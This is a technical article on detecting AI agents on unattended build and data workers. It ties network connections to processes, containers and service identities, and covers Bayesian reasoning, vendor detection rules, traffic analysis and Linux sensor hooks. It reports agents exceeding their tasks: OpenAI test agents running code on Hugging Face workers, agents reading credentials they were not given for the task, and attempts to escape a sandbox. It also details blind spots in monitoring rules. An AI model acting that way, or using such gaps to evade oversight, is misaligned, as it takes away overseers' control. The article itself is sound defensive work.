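# Attributing network connections on automation workers to processes, containers and service identities to detect AI agents

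## Automation workers, their connections and the agents to be detected

An automation worker is a machine, virtual machine or container that takes jobs from a queue or scheduler and runs them without a person present. A job is one unit of work, such as compiling a program, running its tests or converting a dataset to another file format. An AI agent can run on a worker with or without the knowledge of the worker's owner. "Agent" here means a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out successive actions through tools. For example, it runs a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command. Security vendors also call their monitoring software an agent, so "sensor" is the clearer word for software on the worker that records processes, connections and files.

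Agents usually leave traces in network logs. A connection record, the log entry for one network connection, holds a time, a source, a destination, ports and a protocol. On a worker that is not much to go on, because ordinary jobs also download packages, call web services and upload results from the same address, at all hours. Attribution means tying the record to the process, container and job behind it, and to the service identity, which is the non-human account, token or certificate with which a program authenticates to other systems. (Threat-intelligence analysts use the same word for naming a human attacker, which is a different problem.)

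### Three kinds of worker

The most familiar worker is the continuous-integration runner, which builds and tests software whenever a developer changes the code. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, defines runners as the machines that execute jobs in its Actions service. A runner can copy a code repository, install testing software and run commands that evaluate the code. Most GitHub-hosted runners are new virtual machines, but organisations can also supply their own. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* explains that, for these runners, the service looks for an idle one whose labels match the job and requeues the job if that runner does not pick it up within 60 seconds. An "ephemeral" runner is deregistered after one job, while a persistent runner stays running and takes many jobs in turn, often for different projects.

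Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and AI models, runs workers that parse the datasets people upload. According to its *DEVELOPER GUIDE*, the system adds a job to a queue each time someone creates or updates a dataset. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes one type of job that works out how a dataset divides into parts and creates a further job for each part, and another that downloads the whole dataset, converts it to the Parquet format and publishes the result. No employee needs to start these jobs, and the datasets they process come from strangers.

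Workflow engines are the third example. In Apache Airflow, an open-source engine, users write a workflow as a set of tasks with dependencies between them, and a scheduler passes the tasks to workers. According to Apache Airflow's *Architecture Overview*, tasks from one workflow may run on different machines. A worker can be a long-running process or a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines) starts containers. For a standard Python task, the worker starts a supervisor process, which creates a second process to run the user's code. Only the supervisor holds the short-lived token that authenticates the task to Airflow.

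All three run unattended and need credentials to do useful work. GitHub gives each job a token that is limited to one repository and expires when the job ends, but GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within fractions of a second. Other secrets are often stored in environment variables, which a single command can print. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, adds that runners hosted by organisations themselves can usually reach internal networks and may cache credentials.

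The code on a worker also keeps changing, since each job can bring its own. Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model* states that Airflow neither verifies nor sandboxes the code that workflow authors submit, and that these authors can potentially reach the credentials their code uses. GitHub also updates the preinstalled tools on its runners every week, in a rollout that takes several days. A previously unseen program is therefore less suspicious on a build worker than on a database server, since it may be part of a routine update.

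Finally, jobs consist of many short-lived processes. One build can start hundreds of shells, compilers, package managers and test programs, some of which finish in well under a second. The machines can be short-lived too. *Harden-Runner*, StepSecurity's documentation for its commercial runner sensor, argues that traditional security tools struggle with such machines and lack workflow context. StepSecurity has a product to sell, but the difficulty is real, because investigators cannot log in to an ephemeral machine after it is gone to find out which process held a connection. GitHub recommends forwarding the logs of ephemeral runners to outside storage for a similar reason.

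### Unapproved agents, intrusions and approved agents that overstep

A routine software installation can introduce an agent that nobody approved. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that on 17 February 2026 an unauthorised party used a compromised publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI, an AI coding assistant, on the npm package registry. The release contained an extra script that installed OpenClaw, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a self-hosted autonomous AI agent. Cline compared the release with an earlier legitimate version and found that the main program file was byte-for-byte identical and only the version number and the install script had changed. A build worker that reinstalls its tools for every job would run such a script unless its settings block install scripts.

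Cline also stressed that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and poses no security risk. That may be a fair description of the package, but a company whose workers hold deployment keys will still want to know if an agent is installed on those workers. The network log would be of little help before the agent runs. Installing OpenClaw causes a download from a package registry, which is one of the most common connections a build worker makes, and there may not be any traffic to a model until something starts the program.

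In an intrusion driven by a model, an attacker gets code to run on the worker, and an agent rather than a person decides what to run next. The agent program can run on another machine and send commands to the worker.

Approved agents are harder to judge because the program itself is expected to be there. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, run in continuous-integration jobs as well as on laptops, and Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* describes them as editing files, running commands and calling outside tools. A team that lets one of them review code changes has approved the program, its model and probably most of its connections, but it has not approved the agent reading a cloud credential that the review does not require or contacting an internal database. Detecting those actions requires a written record of the agent's task.

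One event can belong to two of these categories, depending on whose worker is in question. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was testing went beyond their evaluation and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers. They were OpenAI's own agents exceeding their task, but intruders to Hugging Face.

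None of the three situations requires a connection to a model API, a network service that returns an AI model's output to a calling program, so watching for such connections can miss all of them. The model may run on the worker, or on another machine that the same organisation or attacker controls. Capable models are available for this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when commercial services refused to process attack data, the company analysed its intrusion on its own infrastructure with GLM-5.2, a model with published weights. Where the agent program runs elsewhere, traffic to the model leaves from that other machine, and the worker's own records show at most a connection to whatever relays the commands.

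A connection to a model service is also not sufficient to identify an agent that should be detected. Microsoft (2025) found a backdoor, which it named SesameOp, that used OpenAI's Assistants API to store and fetch commands. The malware ran the commands it fetched but did not use the API to make decisions. Plenty of harmless software also calls model services. An approved agent contacts its model on every run, whether or not it keeps to its task, so the connection cannot distinguish good runs from bad ones. Elastic, a security-software company, has a detection rule for connections to common model services. It recommends using the rule to establish what normal traffic looks like, rather than relying on it alone to flag malicious control traffic.

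### Processes, sockets and containers

In an invented but ordinary case, a company has a persistent Linux build worker called build-07. During one job, a Python process on build-07 connects to a model API.

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number and can reuse that number after the process ends, so the number identifies a process only on a particular machine at a particular time. A process can start another, in which case the first is called the parent and the second the child. On build-07, the runner software starts a shell for one step of the job, and the shell starts Python. Airflow's supervisor and the process it creates for user code are also parent and child. Each process normally starts with a command line, made up of the program's name and its arguments. With only the name "python3", a process could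 be doing almost anything, but the full command line "python3 -m pytest tests/" suggests that it is running the project's tests.

To use the network, the Python process obtains a socket from the kernel. A socket is an endpoint through which a process sends and receives data. Five values identify the resulting connection:

- the source address and the source port;
- the destination address and the destination port;
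- the protocol, which for web traffic is usually TCP.

An address identifies a machine or network interface, and ports distinguish the connections at that address. Services listen on well-known ports, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic. The kernel usually picks the source port from a range of temporary numbers and reuses it later. The process number is not one of the five values or anywhere else in the packets, so a firewall or router outside build-07 cannot log it.

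Suppose this job also runs in a container. A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine, although they still share the machine's kernel. It starts from an image, a package of files that holds the program and the libraries it needs. The isolation relies largely on namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes its own view of some resource. For example, the Python process can be number 12 inside the container and number 48213 on the host. A network namespace gives the container its own interfaces and addresses. Control groups gather processes together so that the kernel can measure and limit their use of processor time and memory. Container software typically creates a control group for each container, so the group's name often identifies the container.

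A service account, one form of service identity, is an account for software instead of a person. Kubernetes assigns one to every pod. A job on build-07 may hold several service identities, such as a repository token, a cloud credential and a key for the model API. None of them guarantees that the code using it is the code the owner intended. Elastic warns that commands injected into a worker may appear as the activity of a legitimate service account or container.

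### The bare connection record

The company's firewall logs the connection from build-07 as follows.

| Time (UTC) | Source address | Source port | Destination address | Destination port | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-10-05 02:14:07 | 10.20.4.17 | 51844 | 203.0.113.40 | 443 | TCP |

An analyst can trace the source address to the worker build-07. DNS logs show that the worker had just looked up a model provider's address, so the destination is probably a model API. The time and port are not useful clues, because workers routinely run at night and GitHub requires every self-hosted runner to make outbound connections on port 443. GitHub's list of destinations includes its own domains, package stores and any address under blob.core.windows.net, a Microsoft cloud storage domain. GitHub adds that a workflow may need other network resources.

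Matching an address to a worker is easier here than it often is, because Build-07 is persistent and keeps its address. By contrast, eligible Linux jobs on GitHub's own runners can run in either Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, so GitHub warns that workflows that depend on lists of permitted network addresses may fail.

Python does not appear in the record. The analyst does not know which of the processes running at 02:14:07 opened the connection, which job it belonged to, or whose code that job was running. Several explanations fit the record equally well. Tests may be calling the model to check an AI feature in the company's product. An approved coding agent may be reviewing a change. A package may have installed and started an agent that nobody asked for, or an intruder's script may be using the service to relay commands and results, as SesameOp did. The record also has no field for the key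 that the process presented to the model API, which could belong to the project, another team or someone outside the company.

The process was a test if it compared the reply with an expected answer and exited, and an agent if it ran the reply as a command and sent the output back for another round. The firewall could have logged the same six values in both cases.

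## Why the process behind a connection changes what the connection means

The firewall record from build-07 fits a harmless test and an unapproved agent equally well. An analyst with no other evidence has to judge by which of the two is more common, and on most workers that will be the test. Knowing the process behind the connection helps only to the extent that tests and agents differ in their processes. The analyst can calculate how much it helps using Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory.

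### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest when written with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Let A stand for "this job run contains an unapproved agent", L for "this job run is legitimate" and E for a piece of evidence. Then

P(A | E) / P(L | E) = [P(A) / P(L)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | L)]

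where the upright bar means "given". P(A) / P(L) is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the analyst considers E. P(E | A) / P(E | L) is the likelihood ratio: how often E occurs in runs with an unapproved agent, divided by how often it occurs in legitimate runs. Evidence that occurs equally often in both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were, however alarming it looks.

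In an illustrative example, 1,000 legitimate job runs and 2 runs with an unapproved agent contact a model API each day. The legitimate runs include tests of AI features as well as approved agents that keep to their task. If the analyst knows only the destination, the chance that a given run contains an unapproved agent is 2/1,002, or about 0.2%.

The destination is still useful evidence. Suppose the same workers also complete 19,000 legitimate runs a day that never contact a model. Before the analyst looks at any connection, the odds that a given run is an agent run are 2 to 20,000. Every agent run in the example contacts a model API and only 5% of legitimate runs do, so the destination has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the odds to 2 to 1,000. The odds are still low because they started so low, and they will fall as more teams add model calls to their tests.

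The analyst can also look at the process, the container image and the service identity. If 1% of the legitimate runs and 90% of the agent runs show a combination of the three that the analyst would not expect for that job, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90. The odds become 0.002 × 90 = 0.18, which is a probability of 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. Each day, 10 legitimate runs and on average 1.8 agent runs show such a combination, so the analyst has about 12 runs to check, which one person can do, instead of 1,002, which one person cannot.

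A probability of 15% justifies only an investigation. The likelihood ratio would have to be 500 for an unexpected combination to indicate an agent half the time. If 90% of agent runs still showed the combination, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 legitimate runs could show it, which is hard to achieve on machines whose tools change every week.

### When the attribution is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the sensor always identifies the right process. Suppose it attributes 5% of connections to the wrong process, for instance because a proxy opened the connection on the job's behalf, and that all of these connections look unexpected. The share of legitimate runs that look unexpected is then 5% plus 1% of the remaining 95%, or 5.95%. For agent runs, the share is 5% plus 90% of the remaining 95%, or 90.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 15, and the probability of an agent falls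 to about 3%.

| Evidence | Legitimate runs that match, per day | Agent runs that match, per day | Probability of an unapproved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API as destination | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Destination and unexpected combination, no attribution errors | 10 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Destination and unexpected combination, 5% attribution errors | 59.5 | 1.81 | 3% |

Better fields cannot remove the effect of attribution errors. Even if every agent run looked unexpected and no correctly attributed legitimate run did, the errors would still make 5% of legitimate runs look unexpected. The likelihood ratio would then be at most 1/0.05, or 20, and the probability that an unexpected-looking run came from an agent would be at most about 4%. In this example, the company would gain more from halving the error rate than from collecting another field.

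Attribution errors can also hide agents. If the wrong process always looked like a normal one, the likelihood ratio would stay at 90 and the alerts would be as reliable as before, but the analyst would miss 14.5% of agent runs instead of 10%. Nobody would notice this from the alerts, since missed runs do not produce any.

### Why the ratios of separate fields do not simply multiply

The example treats process, image and identity as a single combination because multiplying separate likelihood ratios for each field is correct only if the fields are independent within each group. Among legitimate runs, an unexpected image must not make an unexpected process more likely, and the same must hold among agent runs.

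This condition usually fails on workers. When a team moves a job to a new build image, the program versions and file paths inside it change too. Suppose that 2% of legitimate runs and 90% of agent runs have an unexpected image, and that the figures for an unexpected process are the same. Each field then has a likelihood ratio of 45. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2,025, which would raise the probability from 0.2% to 80%. But if the two always occur together, because the new image contains the new program, the process adds no information once the analyst knows the image. The correct ratio is still 45, and the probability is about 8%.

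For two pieces of evidence E1 and E2, the general form is

P(E1, E2 | A) / P(E1, E2 | L) = [P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | L)] × [P(E2 | E1, A) / P(E2 | E1, L)]

so the ratio for E2 has to come from runs that already show E1. In practice it is easier to count how often the whole combination occurs in runs known to be legitimate. The same caution applies to several alerts about one connection. Three detection rules that all react to the same new program are one piece of evidence.

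### What deployed rules check

Commercial detection rules already combine destinations with some facts about the process. Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025) works on DNS queries, the lookups that turn a domain name into an address. The queried name must match one of more than 120 entries, which range from the large model providers to resellers and chat websites. The process must also meet at least one of these conditions:

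- its name is on a list of interpreters and system tools, which includes PowerShell, Python, Node.js, Java and curl;
- its program carries the signature of one of three publishers, such as the Python Software Foundation;
- its program file is in a folder such as a user's own directory or /tmp and has no trusted signature.

The rule then excludes common browsers, anything under the Windows "Program Files" folders and programs with a trusted signature from certain publishers, including Anthropic and Google. Node.js is on the list of process names, but its publisher, the OpenJS Foundation, is also one of the excluded publishers, so an agent that runs on an officially signed copy of Node.js does not trigger an alert. Elastic's earlier version of the rule did not have this exclusion. Elastic may have added the exclusion to reduce alerts from ordinary JavaScript tools, since it still labels the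 rule's noise as high.

The process conditions make sense on an office computer, where a Python script that contacts a model is fairly unusual. They are much less useful for telling runs apart on a build worker, because tests, build scripts and approved agents also run in interpreters. If, say, 80% of legitimate runs and 90% of agent runs matched the conditions, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1 and the 0.2% would barely change. The query does not include parent processes, container images or service identities. Elastic advises analysts to examine the parent process tree after the alert, so the more informative fields are used only once a person is already investigating.

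Two other rules work in the opposite direction, starting with a known AI tool and checking whether its destination is suspicious. This suits approved agents that exceed their task. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) covers Claude, Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Ollama and similar programs, along with package tools such as npx and yarn. It raises an alert when one of them contacts a domain that has not appeared in the matching records of the previous seven days. The history holds only the domain, so if one developer's editor contacted a site on Monday, a different tool on a different machine can contact it on Thursday without an alert.

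The rule also excludes a long list of common domains, including everything under amazonaws.com, azure.com and github.io. Without these exclusions, it would probably produce too many alerts to be useful. But anyone can rent storage under some of those domains, so the rule could miss an agent that copied source code to a stranger's Amazon storage bucket. For an approved agent on a worker, a short list of the destinations its task requires would be stricter than a general list of reputable ones.

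Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* (2025) uses almost the same list of tools and checks for domain endings that criminals often register, such as .top, .xyz or .zip. Elastic's own list of common model endpoints includes three .xyz addresses, one of them api.together.xyz, the API of a well-known model host. A coding tool that uses this API would match the rule every time it called its model, although Elastic expects few alerts because it assumes that legitimate AI services use endings such as .com, .ai and .io.

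The fourth example, Palo Alto Networks' *Untrusted process contacted LLM API*, describes an alert that checks whether the product considers a process untrusted instead of matching its name against a list. The documentation does not explain how the product decides this. The alert requires the company's own sensor on the host and has a variation for model APIs that are rare in the customer's environment. Like Elastic's rule for common endpoints, it is aimed at malware, specifically attackers who have a model generate a slightly different malicious program each time.

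| Rule | Process | Destination | Operating systems | Learning period | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, common model endpoints | Interpreter or system tool, certain signatures, or unsigned program in certain folders | Listed model service | Windows, macOS | None | Medium |
| Elastic, unusual domain | Named AI or package tool | Domain that is new and not on the exclusion list | macOS | 7 days of history | Medium |
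| Elastic, suspicious top-level domain | Named AI or package tool | Listed ending | Windows, macOS | None | Medium |
| Palo Alto Networks, untrusted process | Untrusted process | Model API | Not stated | 30 days of training, 14 days before activation | Informational; low for a rare model API |

The lowest severity in the table, "informational", fits the arithmetic best because, with realistic prior odds, most contacts between a slightly unusual process and a model API will be harmless. They are still worth storing and combining with other evidence. Ephemeral workers do not exist long enough for a 14-day learning period, so any history has to be kept for each kind of job rather than each machine.

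### The gap on Linux

None of the three Elastic rules covers Linux, which many build and data-processing workers run, as of the versions updated on 9 October 2026 (common endpoints) and 25 September 2026 (the other two). In the rule for suspicious top-level domains, the section for Linux DNS events contains only a comment about returning to it when those events are available.

A complete lack of data no longer seems to be the reason. Elastic's release notes mention improved handling of DNS events with incomplete packet data in its Linux sensor, so the sensor evidently records DNS events. A company could adapt the queries itself. The lists of destinations and tool names would carry over fairly easily, but the signature conditions would not, because Linux programs seldom have the publisher signatures that are common on Windows and macOS.

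Other Elastic rules apply to Linux but detect different things. *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* detects AI tools that encode or compress data and then make an outbound connection. On a build worker, an approved agent packaging a release could also match this rule. *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* detects inbound connections to a local model server, which helps find exposed servers but not agents that call a model elsewhere.

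Two general Elastic rules come closer. *Unusual Linux Network Activity* uses machine learning to find processes with unusual network activity, and *Suspicious Network Activity to the Internet by Previously Unknown Executable* flags programs that have not appeared before. Neither is specific to AI, both have low severity, and the second could alert on every new program a build worker compiles.

### Detection from the network alone

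All of these rules depend on a sensor or logs from the host, but monitoring from the network has advantages. A firewall or network tap also covers machines where the company cannot install a sensor and machines that nobody remembered to list. An intruder who controls a worker may be able to stop its sensor, but cannot easily change logs kept on a separate device.

The usual method is to compare connection destinations with a catalogue of AI services. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe this method's weaknesses, drawing on their work on an open-source agent detector for Windows. A catalogue misses local models, cannot distinguish approved programs from unapproved ones, and cannot list unknown relays, which are servers that pass an agent's requests on to a model under an unrelated domain name. Encrypted Client Hello, a recent addition to the encryption used for web traffic,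 can also hide the server name that network devices could previously read. Canale and Soulis also object that laptops spend much of their time outside the company network, but this matters less here because automation workers normally stay inside it.

An IP address identifies a provider less reliably than a domain name does. Anthropic publishes address ranges that only its API uses, but many providers share addresses with unrelated websites through content-delivery networks. In one experiment, Canale and Soulis ran agents that each held open a connection to one of four such providers. They did this three times, scanning the machine every 15 seconds. All twelve connections lasted the full six minutes, but after 295 seconds no scan could match a connection to its provider, because the name had expired from the computer's DNS cache. A company that stores its DNS queries centrally avoids the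 expiry but still has to match each query to the connection that followed.

Encryption leaves the sizes, directions and timing of packets visible. A model's answer often arrives in many small pieces as it is generated, and an agent alternates between these answers and tool traffic. Several studies show that these patterns reveal a good deal. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) divides encrypted traffic into short time slices and identifies which agent produced it. Its method reached an F1 score of 0.866, according to Canale and Soulis. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found; 1 is perfect.) The paper studies eavesdroppers who want to learn private facts about users, but a company could use the same signals for monitoring.

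*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) calculates 176 statistics from traffic features such as packet lengths, bursts and pauses, without needing the content. It uses them to tell ten downloadable models apart while the prompts stay the same. Canale and Soulis report 97.7% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each model. This is impressive, but identifying the model is not enough to identify an agent, because a test and an agent that use the same model can produce very similar answers.

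The most relevant measurement comes from *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 3,114 runs of AI agents on 20 tasks, such as answering questions, writing code and attacking a deliberately vulnerable web application. It then tested whether 13 existing traffic-analysis methods could separate malicious runs from benign ones without access to the content. The researchers masked the network addresses so that the methods could not succeed by memorising destinations.

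Accuracy means little here because the test set had 189 benign runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled every run benign would have been 90.4% accurate. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but seven of them found fewer than half of the malicious runs, including AWF, which was also 90.4% accurate and found 15%.

Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, was designed to recognise websites in encrypted traffic. It found 85% of the malicious runs (17 of 20) and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign ones (2 of 189), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 80. That is close to the ratio of 90 in the illustrative example, and it required no sensor on the host. But with only two false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 4%. At 4%, the likelihood ratio would be only about 21.

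Detection also depended heavily on what the agent was doing. Four methods found nearly all the attacks on the web application, which involve scanning and other direct network activity, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Li and colleagues explain that these runs look like ordinary programming because encryption hides the code. This is discouraging for build workers, where most approved agents do ordinary programming. Several other methods did reasonably well on all three kinds of misuse, so there is still some signal.

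Some of the identifying information comes from the model calls themselves. In a related test, Li and colleagues measured how well the methods recognised which of five kinds of work an agent was doing. The best was right 72.7% of the time. Retraining eight methods on the model calls alone raised their average accuracy by 5.56 percentage points, while removing the model calls lowered it by 4.31 points. Individual steps were harder to recognise. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2% across 47 groups of actions, and the most common groups accounted for nearly all the correct answers.

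These results do not transfer directly to workers. Every run in the dataset is an agent run, so the study measures how well traffic distinguishes misuse of agents from normal use, not how well it distinguishes agents from compilers and tests. The training and test runs also came from the same tasks, which makes the test easier than detecting a new kind of attack. Li and colleagues also gave each run its own network namespace, which kept its packets apart from those of other runs. An ephemeral worker offers much the same separation. On a persistent worker that runs several jobs behind one address, someone would first have to sort the packets by job, which is itself a form of attribution.

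### Measured gains from process context

A direct test of the argument would compare how well analysts find unapproved agents among runs on real workers that contact a model API, with and without seeing each run's process, image and identity. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest measurement is Canale and Soulis's evaluation on a single Windows workstation.

Canale and Soulis wrote 12 small artificial agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. In most cases the agent contacted a real model service with an invalid key, which the service rejected, and sent harmless commands to a shell. They also ran nine benign workloads. Three were "behavioural twins", which used the same scripts, shells and timing but connected to an ordinary service such as a package index. The others included installing packages, building software and copying a code repository.

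The researchers first tried two rules that use processes and connections but not the identity of the destination. One flags an interpreter that has a connection to port 443 and has a shell among its children or grandchildren. It found 9 of the 12 agents and flagged 4 of the 9 benign workloads. The other accepts any program in place of the interpreter, and found 10 agents with the same 4 false alarms. Their likelihood ratios are only about 1.7 and 1.9. Three of the false alarms came from the deliberately constructed twins, and without them the ratios would be about 4.5 and 5. The fourth was "npm install", the standard command for installing JavaScript packages, which a JavaScript build worker may run in almost every job.

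Canale and Soulis explain the failure formally. They describe a running program p by its behaviour β(p), such as the process tree and the timing of its connections, and its identities ι(p), such as the names of the software and of the remote service. Two programs are twins if they have the same β but different ι. A detector that depends only on β must treat twins alike, so if only one of them is an agent, it either misses the agent or flags the other program. The likelihood ratio of their behaviour is 1, so by Bayes' rule, observing that behaviour doesn't change the odds of which twin is running.

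Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the argument has limits. Real agents and scripts may differ in details that the two simple rules ignore, such as how soon a command follows a model's reply. Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that timing contains usable information.

When Canale and Soulis added the identity of the remote service, along with evidence such as configuration settings, their detector flagged none of the nine benign workloads. It found each of the 12 agents in at least three of the five repetitions, and two of them in only three. The researchers had corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results on the same workloads, so part of this success is unsurprising. Nine workloads are also very few, and no false alarms in nine independent trials is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 28%. Showing that the rate is below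 the 1% of the illustrative example would take about 300 independent trials without a false alarm.

This experiment also adds the facts in reverse order, starting with the process and adding the destination, whereas the analyst of build-07 knows the destination but not the process. A few of the results still bear on the analyst's problem. Four of the agents used providers with shared addresses, and for these the connection alone gave only a low-confidence finding, below the detection threshold. The detector detected them because it also found a shell among their child processes. In another case, a script called a model API but had no tools and started no shell. The detector reported the contact with the model but did not classify the script as a probable agent.

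Canale and Soulis also suggest a rule that continuously watches for a process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. This would catch agents too short-lived for an hourly scan, but they did not test it. Their tests also included only one program that contacted a model API without being an agent, the script without tools, while the workers in the illustrative example run 1,000 legitimate jobs of that kind every day.

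## How a connection is tied to the process that opened it

On Linux, a common source of attribution errors is checking the current process at the wrong moment. The kernel does not store a process ID in a TCP socket, so a sensor must either record the process while it is making its request or search afterwards for the processes that hold the socket open.

### One connection from start to finish

The Python process on build-07, number 48213, uses the model API in five steps.

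1. Python makes a system call, a request from a program to the kernel, named `socket`. The kernel creates the socket and returns a file descriptor, a small number by which the process refers to the socket from then on.
2. Python calls `connect` with the destination, port 443 at 203.0.113.40. The kernel picks source port 51844 and sends the first packet.
3. The server's reply arrives. The network card interrupts a processor, and the kernel marks the connection as established.
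4. Python sends its request and reads the model's answer through the descriptor.
5. Python closes the descriptor, and the kernel exchanges closing packets with the server.

During a system call, the kernel works on behalf of the calling process, so a sensor can read the right process number. Step 3 is different because the interrupt can arrive while any program is running on that processor. Gregg (2018), in *TCP tracepoints*, shows the effect in a trace of curl, a command-line download tool:

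| Change of state | Process running | Source port | Time since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to first packet sent | curl (22384) | 0 | – |
| First packet sent to established | idle task (0) | 63446 | 1.373 ms |
| Established to closing | curl (22384) | 63446 | 176.042 ms |
| Closing to close acknowledged | idle task (0) | 63446 | 0.536 ms |
| Close acknowledged to closed | idle task (0) | 63446 | 0.006 ms |

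The idle task is what a processor runs when it has nothing else to do. Its process ID, 0, is obviously wrong as the owner of a connection. But on a busy build worker, the interrupt is more likely to arrive while a compiler or another job's test is running. If a sensor recorded that program as the owner, the attribution would be wrong but look normal.

The trace also has a source port of 0 at the first change of state, when curl was the running process, because the kernel had not yet chosen a port. When the connection was established, the trace had the port, but curl was not the running process. Curl and the port appeared together only when curl closed the connection. To produce a complete and correct record as soon as a connection opens, a sensor therefore usually has to combine information from two moments.

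### Polling the list of open sockets

A polling sensor takes a snapshot of the open sockets at regular intervals. Linux presents information about processes and sockets as files in the /proc directory, and the sensor matches two parts of that directory.

The file /proc/net/tcp lists the addresses, ports and state of each TCP socket, and an inode number that identifies the socket. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_net(5)*, it also lists the user ID of the socket's creator. The table does not include a process number, and the user ID is little help on a worker where every job runs as the same user. The sensor therefore searches every process's /proc/PID/fd directory, where PID is the process number. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_fd(5)* explains that an open socket appears there as a link such as `socket:[2248868]`, where the number is the inode. A process has the socket open if its directory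 contains a link with the inode from the table.

The sensor needs elevated permissions to read these links for other users' processes. It also has to read a separate socket table for each network namespace, because /proc/net covers only the namespace of the process that reads it. A sensor that reads only the host's table would miss the connections of any container with its own network namespace.

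The main weakness of taking snapshots is that they can miss short connections. If a connection stays open for d seconds and the sensor takes a snapshot every T seconds, where d is less than T, the chance that a snapshot catches it is d/T. Gregg's curl connection lasted about 0.18 seconds, so a sensor that polls every 15 seconds would catch it about 1.2% of the time, and one that polls every second about 18%. After a connection closes, the table may still list it as finished for up to a minute, but the entry no longer has an inode that leads to a process.

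Polling is therefore more likely to catch an agent's long connections than its short ones. A sensor that takes a snapshot every 15 seconds would catch the six-minute model connections in Canale and Soulis's experiment. If one of those agents had used curl to upload a stolen key in a fifth of a second, the same sensor would almost certainly have missed the upload.

### The audit subsystem

The Linux audit subsystem logs system calls that match a rule, so a rule for `connect` can record even brief connections. With this rule, the connection from build-07 would produce an entry with process number 48213, its parent's number, the path of the Python program and the result of the call. A linked entry would hold the destination in hexadecimal, beginning 020001BBCB007128, where 01BB is port 443 and CB007128 is address 203.0.113.40.

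The entry lacks the source port, so an analyst has to match the entry to the firewall's record by time and destination. That is enough when only one process contacted the model API around 02:14:07. If two jobs on build-07 did so within the same second, the analyst cannot tell from these entries which one used port 51844.

Many programs, including those written for Node.js, open connections without waiting for the server's reply. The `connect` call returns immediately with a code that means "in progress", and the audit log marks it as unsuccessful even if the connection opens a millisecond later. A company that keeps only successful calls to reduce log volume would discard the records of these connections.

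### Where an eBPF program can attach

eBPF is a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel itself. Before the kernel accepts such a program, its verifier checks that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. The sensor then attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's code, and the program runs whenever execution reaches that point. It can call helper functions, one of which returns the number of the process currently running on that processor. It can also store data in tables called maps, which the rest of the sensor reads from outside the kernel.

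What a sensor records depends on which hook it uses. A hook at the start of the `connect` system call provides the right process and the requested destination but, like the audit log, normally no source port. The destination is still in the program's memory at that point, so a malicious program could change it after the sensor reads it and before the kernel copies it. A program can also request a connection through Linux's io_uring interface without calling `connect`, and a hook on that call would miss the request.

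Hooks deeper in the kernel avoid most of these problems. Convis, an open-source tool from the network-monitoring company Kentik, attaches to `tcp_v4_connect`, the kernel function that opens TCP connections over IPv4. Glozer explains in *Convis* that the tool intercepts both the function's entry and its exit. When the function exits successfully, the kernel has chosen the source port and the calling process is still running, so a single hook can supply all five values and the owner. The disadvantage is maintenance, because `tcp_v4_connect` is an internal function that developers may rename or restructure in a later kernel. IPv6 connections use a separate function, which needs its own hook.

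Linux provides a more stable alternative for control groups. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK* describes programs that run when a process in the group creates, binds or releases a socket. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* describes programs that run when a process calls `connect`, among other calls. Both types can read the current process number. A company can attach a program to the control group of one job's container to monitor that container separately, or to the top-level group to cover the whole worker.

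These programs can also block a connection or change its destination. One example in the documentation redirects connections for port 60000 at one address to port 60123 on the local machine, and returns the original address if the connecting process later checks its destination. If another tool on the worker redirects connections this way, the sensor and the firewall may record different destinations for the same connection.

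The last option is `inet_sock_set_state`, the hook Gregg used for his trace. It runs whenever a TCP connection changes state, supplies both addresses and both ports, and can show how long the connection lasted. Kernel developers intend it for outside use, so it is less likely to change than an internal function. But Gregg calls its process information "best-effort", and his trace shows why. The hook is useful for recording that a connection opened or closed, if the sensor identifies the owning process another way.

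### Early attempts to attribute packets

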